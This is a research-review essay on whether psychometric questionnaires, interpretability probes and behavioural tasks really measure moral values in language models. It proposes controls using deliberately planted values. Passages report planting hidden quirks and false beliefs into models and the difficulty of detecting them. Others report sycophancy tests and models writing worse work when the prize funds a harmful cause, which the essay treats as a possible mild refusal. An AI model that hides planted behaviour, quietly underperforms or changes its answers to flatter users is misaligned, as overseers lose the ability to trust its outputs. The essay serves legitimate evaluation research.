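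The high chance level for work engagement is more likely due to strong correlations among all its items than to its number of items and factors. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute it to the questionnaire's 17 items and three factors, but these can't fully explain it, because the work performance questionnaire has 18 items and three factors and a chance level less than half as high. When every item loads on the factors to a similar degree, shuffling the labels changes little. In people, the internal consistency of the whole questionnaire is 0.93 for work engagement and 0.92 for attitudes to change, but only 0.72 for work performance, which also asks about counterproductive behaviour.

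A study that matches a model's factors to the moral foundations would need a separate permutation null for each questionnaire, repeating the whole search for every shuffle, including any choice of how many factors to extract. Even then, passing the test wouldn't rule out an effect of wording. Shuffling the labels separates each item's loadings from its text, so a model that only groups similar sentences would also beat the shuffled tables.

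### Habits of answering

Some respondents agree with almost everything, whatever the item is about. Questionnaires detect this with reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait. "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item for neuroticism and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

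$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ the trait, $b_i$ the respondent's leaning towards one end of the scale, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ noise. The key $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent who worries a great deal answers 5 and 1 to the two items. One who answers 4 to both has a leaning of +1 and a trait score of 3, exactly at the midpoint.

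The formula leads to a simple test across many respondents. The covariance between their average forward-keyed and average reverse-keyed answers is the variance of the leanings minus the variance of the traits:

$$\text{Cov}(\bar R_f, \bar R_r) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

A negative correlation means traits explain more of the differences between respondents than leanings do, and a positive one means leanings explain more. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared them with 20,993 people. Across the five traits, the correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models. Leanings accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people.

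Excluding the five models that gave the same answer to every item changed none of the signs. The share may be lower for the strongest current models, because the 46 open models had at most 70 billion parameters and the ten proprietary ones leaned less. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others strongly favour "no", so a researcher cannot remove the leaning by subtracting the same correction from every model.

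These results concern personality and attitudes to risk, but the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* is more vulnerable to the problem because it has no reverse-keyed items. Suppose a model's leaning accounts for 85% of the variation between models in every foundation score, and the rest is independent. Any two foundations would then correlate at 0.85 across models, and factor analysis would produce a strong general factor that looks like moral concern. A ranking of the foundations is safer, because the leaning adds the same amount to each of them and so can't put loyalty above care.

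Persona prompts can hide this problem. For all 31 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested repeatedly, the correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers was negative, as it is in people. The results probably differ because they compared personas within each model, and the personas supplied real variation in attitudes. A questionnaire could therefore recover planted personas well and still measure mainly leanings when researchers use it to compare ordinary models. The control would reveal this if it also included reversed versions of the moral items, such as a statement that cruelty hardly matters, and simulated respondents that have a leaning but no values.

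Models also differ in ways that a reversed item doesn't expose. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including values, personality, empathy and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, based on its strongest factor, and looked for dimensions common to all 45 scores. One dimension explained 47.1% of the variance, and the next 12.0%. In random data of the same size, the largest dimension would explain only about 8%, so the common structure is real. The 47.1% figure is probably somewhat inflated, because a tendency that affects every questionnaire is likely to be the strongest factor in many of them.

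To find out what this dimension represented, Plisiecki and colleagues asked three raters who didn't know the hypothesis to judge the content of 300 items. Models that scored high on the dimension tended to endorse items about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations, and tended not to endorse socially desirable ones. Six rated properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly the items were related to the dimension. The team also asked the models to answer as a typical human. This instruction reduced disagreement between models on some items, and a score based on those items correlated at 0.86 with the dimension. This supports the idea that models differ in how readily they claim human experience.

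If two models differ on a moral questionnaire, the reason may only be that one is more willing to talk about itself as a person. Researchers can check by giving the same models several non-moral questionnaires, estimating the dimension those questionnaires have in common, and testing whether the moral difference remains after removing that dimension. They could also train a model to deny having any feelings, without changing its advice on moral questions, and see whether its moral profile changes.

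A general tendency can produce apparent relationships as well as apparent profiles. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven chains in which one attitude might influence a third through a second. They chose these chains because people's answers gave no clear evidence of the indirect effect. In the models' combined answers, four of the seven indirect effects were significant. A study of how moral values influence one another could include such chains as placebos.

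### Consistent preferences about nothing moral

Forced choices avoid some of these problems because a model can't agree with everything, but it can still rank options consistently without ranking them morally. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and invented cities. They presented each pair in both orders with 50 wordings of the question. All five models in their main comparison preferred larger numbers, which won 70% to 79% of the time. As a baseline, they assigned random but fixed rankings to the same numbers. Under these rankings, the larger number won 41% to 55% of the time.

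A preference for large numbers could confound moral research, because many dilemmas vary the number of lives at stake. A model that picks the option with the larger figure would seem to care about saving more people. It is unclear whether the preference carries over from bare numbers to dilemmas, but researchers can easily test for it by keeping the figures and replacing the lives with something of no moral importance, such as pebbles. If the choices follow the same curve for pebbles as for lives, they are poor evidence of concern for lives.

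### Circuits that judge everything

The same difficulty arises inside the network, where a component that affects moral answers may also affect every other kind of judgment. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* examines this in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A component that changes the answer to a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" could be responding to the moral content, the request for a judgment of someone's conduct, or the word "morally".

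The researchers first looked for attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, that affect a model's moral verdicts. They used pairs of phrases that differ in a few words and call for opposite verdicts. They ran the worse version of each pair, replaced one head's output with its output from the better version, and measured how far the model's verdict moved. The verdict was the probability of 14 approving words, such as "justified", minus that of 14 disapproving ones. In each model they selected the ten heads whose effect was most clearly larger on moral pairs than on neutral descriptions of things like the weather.

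The heads looked moral by that comparison. In 13 of the 14 models, the ten heads' share of the total effect was 1.3 to 2.1 times as large on moral pairs as on neutral ones, even after the researchers corrected for larger effects on moral pairs in general. But these figures came from the pairs used to select the heads, and the neutral pairs differed from the moral ones in content, final words and possible answers.

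The main test used new pairs and closer controls. Five annotators, who didn't know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs, and 227 met the criteria for inclusion. Of these, 80 were moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Another 107 involved a different norm: etiquette, taste, the quality of evidence, or prudence, such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a first camping trip. The remaining 40 described good and bad things but involved no judgement of anyone's conduct. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators' moral ratings averaged 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

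For each pair, the share $s$ is the combined effect of the ten heads divided by the combined effect of all heads. The test statistic is the ratio of the average shares,

$$\rho = \frac{\bar s_{\text{moral}}}{\bar s_{\text{other norms}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the heads contribute equally to moral and other verdicts. With "morally" at the end of the prompt, the ratio over all 14 models was 1.00, with a 97.5% interval of 0.92 to 1.07. Without the word, it was 0.90, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.96. Both intervals lie between 0.8 and 1.25, the range the researchers had set in advance as meaning no meaningful specialisation, so this is a finding of equivalence rather than just a failure to find a difference.

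These heads are important for the models' moral answers. When the prompt included "morally", replacing the heads' output with its average removed 23% of the preference for the better version in moral pairs and 28% in pairs about other norms. On ordinary ethical scenarios from an existing benchmark, the same replacement removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. Someone who tested only moral prompts and neutral descriptions would therefore have had good reason to call these heads a moral circuit.

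Heads chosen for their large effects on moral pairs will tend to favour other moral pairs slightly, even if morality has nothing to do with it. To control for this, the researchers chose ten heads using half of the moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same with pairs about other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads chosen on moral pairs favoured moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04, and the heads chosen on pairs about other norms favoured those pairs by 1.01. The heads chosen for morality were therefore about as specialised as the heads chosen for other norms.

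Many of the supposedly moral features were detectors of the word "morally". The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that separated moral from neutral prompts. In all 14 sets, these features responded to neutral phrases ending in "is morally", such as one about the harvest after a rainy season, at 70% to 99% of their strength on moral phrases. When the researchers removed the word from moral phrases, the response fell to between 1% and 33% of its former strength.

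The models do contain information about what is moral. When they had to complete a phrase with "is a matter of", all 14 gave the highest probability to the annotators' chosen standard in 81% to 92% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. In seven of eight smaller models, removing the internal direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% and affected other verdicts less or not at all. However, the models' moral verdicts depend mostly on mechanisms that also produce verdicts about manners and camping preparations.

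The finding about heads also depends on the answer format. When models chose between two options labelled A and B, removing the heads had a larger effect than removing any random set in only about half of the models. Many moral measurements use that format, so the result may not carry over to them.

### How close the comparison has to be

Reblitz-Richardson compared the six moral foundations with six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The directions for the non-moral concepts were almost unrelated to one another, with an average similarity of 0.013, compared with 0.26 for the foundations. All six non-moral probes classified their sentences perfectly at their best layer, so failed probes don't explain the low similarity.

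The main analysis avoided an artefact by matching each group of sentences with its own neutral counterparts. When Reblitz-Richardson instead compared six non-moral concepts with one common pool of 40 neutral sentences, the average similarity between their directions rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure. Each direction then contained the same difference between loaded and neutral text, which made them all look related.

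This weakens a replication later in the same paper, which used moral vignettes from another research group. The directions for the six foundations again had positive similarities, from 0.42 to 0.62. However, the replication compared all the vignettes with a common neutral baseline, and the paper's control shows that this can produce positive similarities without any moral content. The paper attributes the high values to the small number of vignettes, but the common baseline could explain them too.

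The matched set is also limited as a comparison, because tense, topic and grammaticality have little to do with one another, while the moral foundations all concern good and bad conduct. It isn't surprising that the matched set's directions are unrelated. A closer comparison would use six related but non-moral concepts, such as different emotions or different kinds of imprudence. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study didn't run a control for emotion. Since the heads in the other study served every kind of norm, it is quite possible that much of the 0.26 reflects evaluation in general.

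### Four cases to run together

None of these studies describes a complete set of controls for a planted moral value, but their methods suggest one with four cases. The example is again "loyalty above care", assuming the original model doesn't already have that ranking.

| Case | Example | Expected verdict on "loyalty above care" | What the opposite verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted moral pattern | Training on advice that sides with a friend instead of sparing a stranger harm | Present | The pipeline misses the value, if the installation check succeeded |
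| Planted non-moral pattern of equal strength | Training on travel advice that always prefers scenery to speed | Absent | The pipeline responds to any consistent preference |
| Neutral training | The same travel questions, with scenery preferred in a random half | Absent | Training, item wording or a habit of answering is enough |
| Random answers | A program that shuffles the original model's answers among the items | Absent | The scoring or the analysis creates the pattern |

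The two travel cases use the same questions and the same amount of training, and differ only in whether the answers follow a rule. A difference between their test results therefore shows the effect of a consistent preference. Shuffling the original model's answers preserves how it uses the scale, such as a tendency to give high ratings, but breaks the link between answer and item. For forced choices, the program can choose at random. Its answers have to go through every later step, including any averaging, because pooling alone can create an order.

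If the claim is more general, for instance that a model has some stable moral ranking, the pipeline should give the same verdict after neutral training as it does for the original model. Only the random answers should then reliably produce "absent".

Equal strength must be measured by results, since the same amount of training can plant one preference firmly and another hardly at all. The team could adjust the training until both models choose the trained option in 80% of new cases. It should also build a travel questionnaire in the same format as the moral one and confirm that the pipeline finds the preference for scenery there. Otherwise, a result of "absent" on the moral questionnaire might only mean that training had failed to plant that preference.

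Scenery and speed may be too easy a comparison, as the weather was for the attention heads. In a stricter version, the team plants a ranking of two other norms, such as prudence above politeness. Only this version is informative for a pipeline that reads internal states, and the team should run it both with and without moral words in the prompts.

Suppose a team prepares 20 cases of each kind, and the pipeline reports "loyalty above care" in 18 with the moral pattern, 12 with the non-moral pattern, 2 with neutral training and 1 with random answers. The ratio of sensitivity to false-positive rate is 0.90/0.05, or 18, when the comparison is with random answers, and 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, when it is with the non-moral pattern. Starting from even odds, the probability that a model with a positive verdict has the moral ranking is 95% if the only alternative is random answering, and 60% if the alternative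 is some other consistent preference. Combining the 60 cases without the moral pattern gives a false-positive rate of 25% and a ratio of 3.6, which matches neither comparison. The team should report the rates separately and judge a verdict against the most plausible alternative for the model in question, which for a modern chatbot is rarely random answering.

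## What recovering a planted value says about a model's own values

Suppose a pipeline reports "loyalty above care" in 18 of 20 models that a team trained to have that ranking, and in 2 of 20 trained on neutral material. The team now knows that its pipeline can detect this ranking when it is planted in this way and at this strength. But the team built the pipeline to study models without planted values. To interpret a result from one of those models, it must also assume that values acquired in ordinary training show up in a model's answers the same way planted ones do.

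For an untouched model, the likelihood ratio of a verdict depends on the pipeline's sensitivity to rankings that arose without planting, but the team has measured only its sensitivity to planted ones, which is 0.9. If the two sensitivities are equal, a null verdict lowers a probability of 50% to 10%. If the sensitivity to unplanted rankings is 0.3, the same verdict lowers it only to 44%. A positive verdict is weakened less, raising the probability to 75% instead of 90%. The assumption that the sensitivities are equal therefore matters most when researchers claim that a model lacks a value.

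The difference between planted and natural values matters less when a control fails, because a pipeline that misses planted values will also miss natural ones if those are harder to detect.

### Are planted values easier to find?

There are good reasons to doubt that a method that recovers a planted value would also recover a natural one. Training on advice that always sides with a friend produces a simple preference, whereas a natural concern for loyalty might depend on who the friend is and what they did. The planted value may also be stronger than any natural one, and the training advice may resemble the questionnaire items.

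Research on internal states supports the worry about strength. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared seven models with versions fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. The difference in activations on the first few tokens of a text was enough to reveal the subject of the training. The paper attributes this to training examples that all share one subject, and mixing in unrelated data weakened the traces. Values from ordinary training may leave no such trace because they come from varied text.

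*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether the method of planting matters. The researchers planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that nearly all the versions of a quirk appeared about equally often in the models' answers. Most of the methods added a quirk to a finished model. The most realistic one repeated a stage of the model's original fine-tuning with some of the data altered, so that the model learned the quirk alongside everything else. The researchers also trained "student" models on text written by the models with quirks.

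They then used four tools to look for the quirks in the models' activations. Detection varied widely between models that showed a quirk equally often. Quirks from the realistic method were often harder to find, and those in the student models were generally much harder. A detection rate measured on one kind of planted model can therefore be far too high for another, even when both show the quirk equally often.

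The models had about a billion parameters, and the tools read activations rather than answers. A questionnaire may be less affected, because the researchers had matched the models on their answers. But they used prompts that bring out the quirk, and a questionnaire item about loyalty may not bring out a natural concern for loyalty the way those prompts bring out the quirk.

Planted values aren't always easier to find than natural ones. Wang and colleagues tested one of the tools, the logit lens, which translates activations into words, on 19 models from the same collection. It recovered the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Damage from training can thus hide a planted value, and the control then understates how well the tool would work on an undamaged model. Because the control can either overstate or understate a tool's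 performance, no fixed correction converts the detection rate for planted values into the rate for natural ones.

### Varying how the value is planted

A team can't measure sensitivity to natural values directly, but it can check whether sensitivity to planted values depends on the planting method. It could plant "loyalty above care" by using persona prompts, training on advice, altering part of the original fine-tuning data, and training student models on another model's text. It would repeat each method at several doses and run the pipeline with reworded items that share no distinctive vocabulary with the training data.

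Suppose the pipeline detects 19 of 20 persona prompts, 17 of 20 models trained on advice, 10 of 20 with altered fine-tuning data and 7 of 20 students. The overall rate of 66% isn't meaningful because it depends on how many cases of each kind the team chose to make. The decline across the four methods suggests that the pipeline depends partly on something that comes with the easier methods, so the team should use the 50% or 35% figure to interpret a null verdict on an untouched model. If all four rates were close to 90%, the premise would be much more credible but still unproven, because someone would have created every case deliberately.

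Values that developers deliberately train into released models offer another check, because they come from ordinary training and the model's behaviour can confirm them. For example, *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that every model asked to send money to a "Hamas-linked Charity" refused. A pipeline that found no aversion to funding violence in those models would clearly be wrong. But these values may be unusually strong, so detecting them doesn't show that a pipeline can detect subtler values that nobody intended.

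### Preferences that fail as incentives

Even if a pipeline measures a natural ranking correctly, the ranking may have little influence on what the model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this with the utilities that predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations as competition entries. Each model was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a stated outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a certain nationality from terminal illness. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two texts without knowing which outcome went with which.

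If the rankings worked as incentives, the models should have written better for outcomes they ranked highly. Texts written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, and the advantage wasn't significant in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. A larger gap between the two outcomes' utilities made no difference. The result was also null when the models could reason before writing essays.

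As a positive control for the judging, the study added an appeal to try hard. The resulting texts won 76.8% of the time, with a significant advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. The models could therefore write better, and the judges could notice the improvement. These figures also help bound the null result, because even at the top of its interval, the average effect of a preferred outcome is less than a third of the effect of the word "world-class".

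But an appeal to try hard doesn't show that a model with a strong value would write better to serve that value. A model trained to do its best for every user might have firm values and still not vary its effort. To find out, researchers could train a model to care strongly about one outcome, confirm that its choices reflect this, and then offer that outcome as the prize. If the writing didn't improve, the competition would be a poor test of whether values motivate a model.

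One result in the same study suggests that consequences can matter. When the prize would fund something harmful, the model's text won only 40.5% of comparisons with one written with no prize on offer. The researchers had removed outright refusals and chosen the harmful causes without using the models' rankings. Developers' training against harm may therefore affect writing quality where fitted utilities don't, although the poorer texts could also be a mild form of refusal.

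Betley and colleagues found stronger links between stated preferences and behaviour. They had models rate 100 leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, asked them to pick at random between two of the activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's rating of an activity had a 0.82 correlation with how often it picked that activity. When the model had a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. The researchers couldn't rule out that the ratings may partly reflect what the model treats as good for the friends. Two Claude models showed no bias toward activities they had rated higher when they reasoned at maximum length.

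Another of their experiments is closer to the writing competition because it measures effort. The models had to send bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always returned an error, and the researchers counted the attempts. The correlation between the number of attempts and the model's rated liking for the recipient was 0.62 in Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 in GPT-5.5 and 0.42 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. With about 15 recipients per model, only the first correlation is clearly above zero by the usual approximation. The researchers call the experiment exploratory.

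Both sets of results could be right. Picking an activity and retrying a payment are decisions, like the forced choices used to measure utilities, but a model doesn't decide the quality of an essay in one step. Measured preferences might therefore carry over to other decisions better than to the quality of work. But the two studies used different models, so comparing them can't settle this.

### Questionnaires and choices in context

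Questionnaire scores have predicted decisions less well than fitted utilities have. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 Reddit requests for advice into 15,000 questions with four possible actions, each expressing a different one of Schwartz's values. They gave ten models these questions and a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire. The correlation between a model's questionnaire scores and the values expressed by its chosen actions averaged 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people. The researchers call this a gap between knowledge and action.

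The size of the gap is very uncertain. A correlation across ten values is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, and testing ten models adds little information because they chose almost identical actions. The scenarios may also measure something other than values. Individual people differed widely in their choices, yet the human average matched the models almost perfectly (r = 0.99), probably because some of the proposed actions were better advice than others, whatever the adviser's values.

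A second experiment in the study works as a positive control, although the researchers present it differently. They told four models to choose the action that best reflected a given value, and the models succeeded 88.7% of the time. When they told the models to answer as a person who holds that value, accuracy fell by at most 3.9% on average in any model and by at most 6.6% for any one value. Huang and colleagues interpret the drop as resistance to role-play. But accuracy was still about 85%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the scenarios can detect a value planted by a prompt. This makes it less likely that the low correlation with the questionnaire is due to insensitive scenarios, although the scenarios may detect only values strong enough to override good advice.

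Jung and colleagues studied sexism and racism as well as moral foundations. They compared models' scores on a sexism questionnaire with the wording of the models' reference letters for men and women, and scores on a racism questionnaire with the neighbourhoods the models recommended to Black and white users. Both correlations across models were negative, so models with less prejudiced questionnaire scores tended to produce more biased letters and recommendations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score, but its letters for women contained many words about warmth and community.

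The same questionnaires had passed a check against psychological theory. As in people, sexism correlated with racism (0.47), respect for authority correlated with the protective kind of sexism (0.43), and concern for fairness correlated negatively with the hostile kind (−0.37). With 17 models, a correlation in the predicted direction has to reach about 0.41 to be significant, so only the first two are. All three could arise if models differ mainly in how consistently they give socially approved answers. That would also explain why the questionnaires failed to predict behaviour, since Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women may trigger safety training that a request for a letter doesn't.

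Some of the gap may come from how researchers ask the questions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values in 24 models, first from direct comparisons between values and then from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In Llama 3.1 405B, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the direct comparisons and the researchers excluded those answers. Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas too brought the correlation close to zero or below in many models, because few definite choices remained.

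Preferring the format with the highest correlation would be circular, since whether stated values match choices is the question under study. A planted ranking would provide an independent standard, because researchers could see which format recovers it. Mahajan and colleagues came close to this when they put each model's own stated ranking in the prompt before the dilemmas. The match between ranking and choices improved in only a few models and got worse in many, including the Claude models. A prompted value showed up easily in Huang and colleagues' scenarios, but they tested one value at a time and included a matching action among the options. Following a ranking of 16 values is harder, so a failure to recover a full ranking from dilemmas is weak evidence that the model has none.

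Some measured preferences stay about the same across settings. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), one preference weight was high for every model in tasks designed to measure it and much lower in strategic games, but the weight on inequality was close to zero in both.

### Testing one planted model on answers and actions

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a complete test, though it planted personality traits rather than moral values. The researchers gave 12 models an agreeable persona, then a personality questionnaire and a sycophancy test. The sycophancy test measured whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when shown the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers used a regression to test how well each score predicted the persona. A one-standard-deviation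 rise in the agreeableness score multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by more than 35, while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by at most 1.4. A persona with strong self-control likewise changed the models' questionnaire answers but not their behavior in a gambling task.

This is good evidence that a prompt can change a model's self-description while barely changing related behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the planted trait was superficial, because an agreeable person doesn't have to give up a moral judgment when someone disagrees, and the link Han and colleagues expected between the trait and the behaviour comes from research on people. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated communities, prompted values did have large effects on behaviour.

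A team could test "loyalty above care" by training models on advice and then giving them both the questionnaire and a task with consequences. In the task, the model might have to divide a user's small relief fund between the user's friend and a stranger in greater need. Besides taking the usual precautions of using unrelated training data and neutral models, the team would explicitly instruct an ordinary model to put the friend first, to confirm that the task can detect loyalty.

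| Questionnaire | Relief fund | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Detects loyalty | Favours the friend | Both tests can register this planted value |
| Detects loyalty | No change | Training changed the model's self-description only, provided the explicit instruction did affect the task |
| Misses loyalty | Favours the friend | The questionnaire misses a value that guides action |
| Misses loyalty | No change | The planting failed, or both tests are insensitive |

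The second row describes a real possibility, since training on survey ratings changed verdicts on everyday conflicts much more in one of Nie and colleagues' models than in the others. The third row also needs care, because experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a surface feature of the examples, such as favouring whoever the user mentions first. The task should therefore vary the order in which people are mentioned.

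Planting at several doses would also allow a direct test of the premise about natural values. Suppose that in the planted models, each extra point of loyalty on the questionnaire goes with an extra 5% of the fund for the friend. The team then tests several untouched models whose loyalty scores differ by up to 4 points. If natural differences in the score mean the same thing as planted ones, the friend's share should rise with the score and differ by up to about 20 percentage points. If the shares are unrelated to the scores, the questionnaire is measuring something else in untouched models, and its success with planted models is little evidence that it works on untouched ones. The results of Jung and colleagues make this outcome quite plausible.

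### Checking answers against theory

Alexander and Kling avoid the premise by testing the unmodified model directly. Their method comes from economics, where researchers ask people what they would pay for things with no market price. Nobody knows the true values, but theory predicts how answers should change. In their survey about cleaner water, support should fall as the tax rises. A policy that delivers everything another does, and more, should be worth at least as much. A distant watershed should be worth less than the household's own, and richer households should be willing to pay more.

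An adviser who recommends paying less for strictly more has made a mistake, whereas a person who answers the survey that way may just have unusual tastes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o made this mistake in five of eight comparisons, valuing an entire region less than the local watershed inside it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent across question formats. It gave median answers of $575 to $1,650 when asked for the highest acceptable tax, yet it had recommended voting yes at $3,000 every time.

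A planted control could miss these faults. A pipeline might recover every planted value from models trained to have one, even if an untouched model's answers to the same questions follow no sensible pattern. By checking answers against theory, researchers can find this problem in the model they care about without assuming anything about how natural values compare with planted ones.

But theory predicts only some answers. It predicts that a severe betrayal should be judged more wrong than a minor one, but not whether loyalty should rank above care. If a scoring program swapped the labels for loyalty and care, the answers could still satisfy every prediction about severity. A planted ranking would reveal the mistake. Researchers also can't use theory to work out how weak a value must be for the pipeline to miss it. Neither method establishes that a value guides action, which Alexander and Kling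 leave open because the model never has to give anything up.

A simulated adviser could pass the tests with a simple rule of thumb, recommending any tax up to 2% of the household's income, or 1% if the watershed is somewhere else. Its support would fall as the tax rises, and it would recommend paying more for richer households and less for distant water. The rule ignores how much cleaner the water gets, but it would still pass the comparison between policies, because that test only requires the larger improvement to be worth at least as much as the smaller one. Requiring it to be worth strictly more would catch this rule. Claude Sonnet 5 would probably pass the stricter test, since its estimates for the local watershed were about $1,800 a year for the larger improvement and $1,200 for the smaller one. A more elaborate rule could also pass, and researchers could look for one by planting candidate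 rules and running the tests on them.
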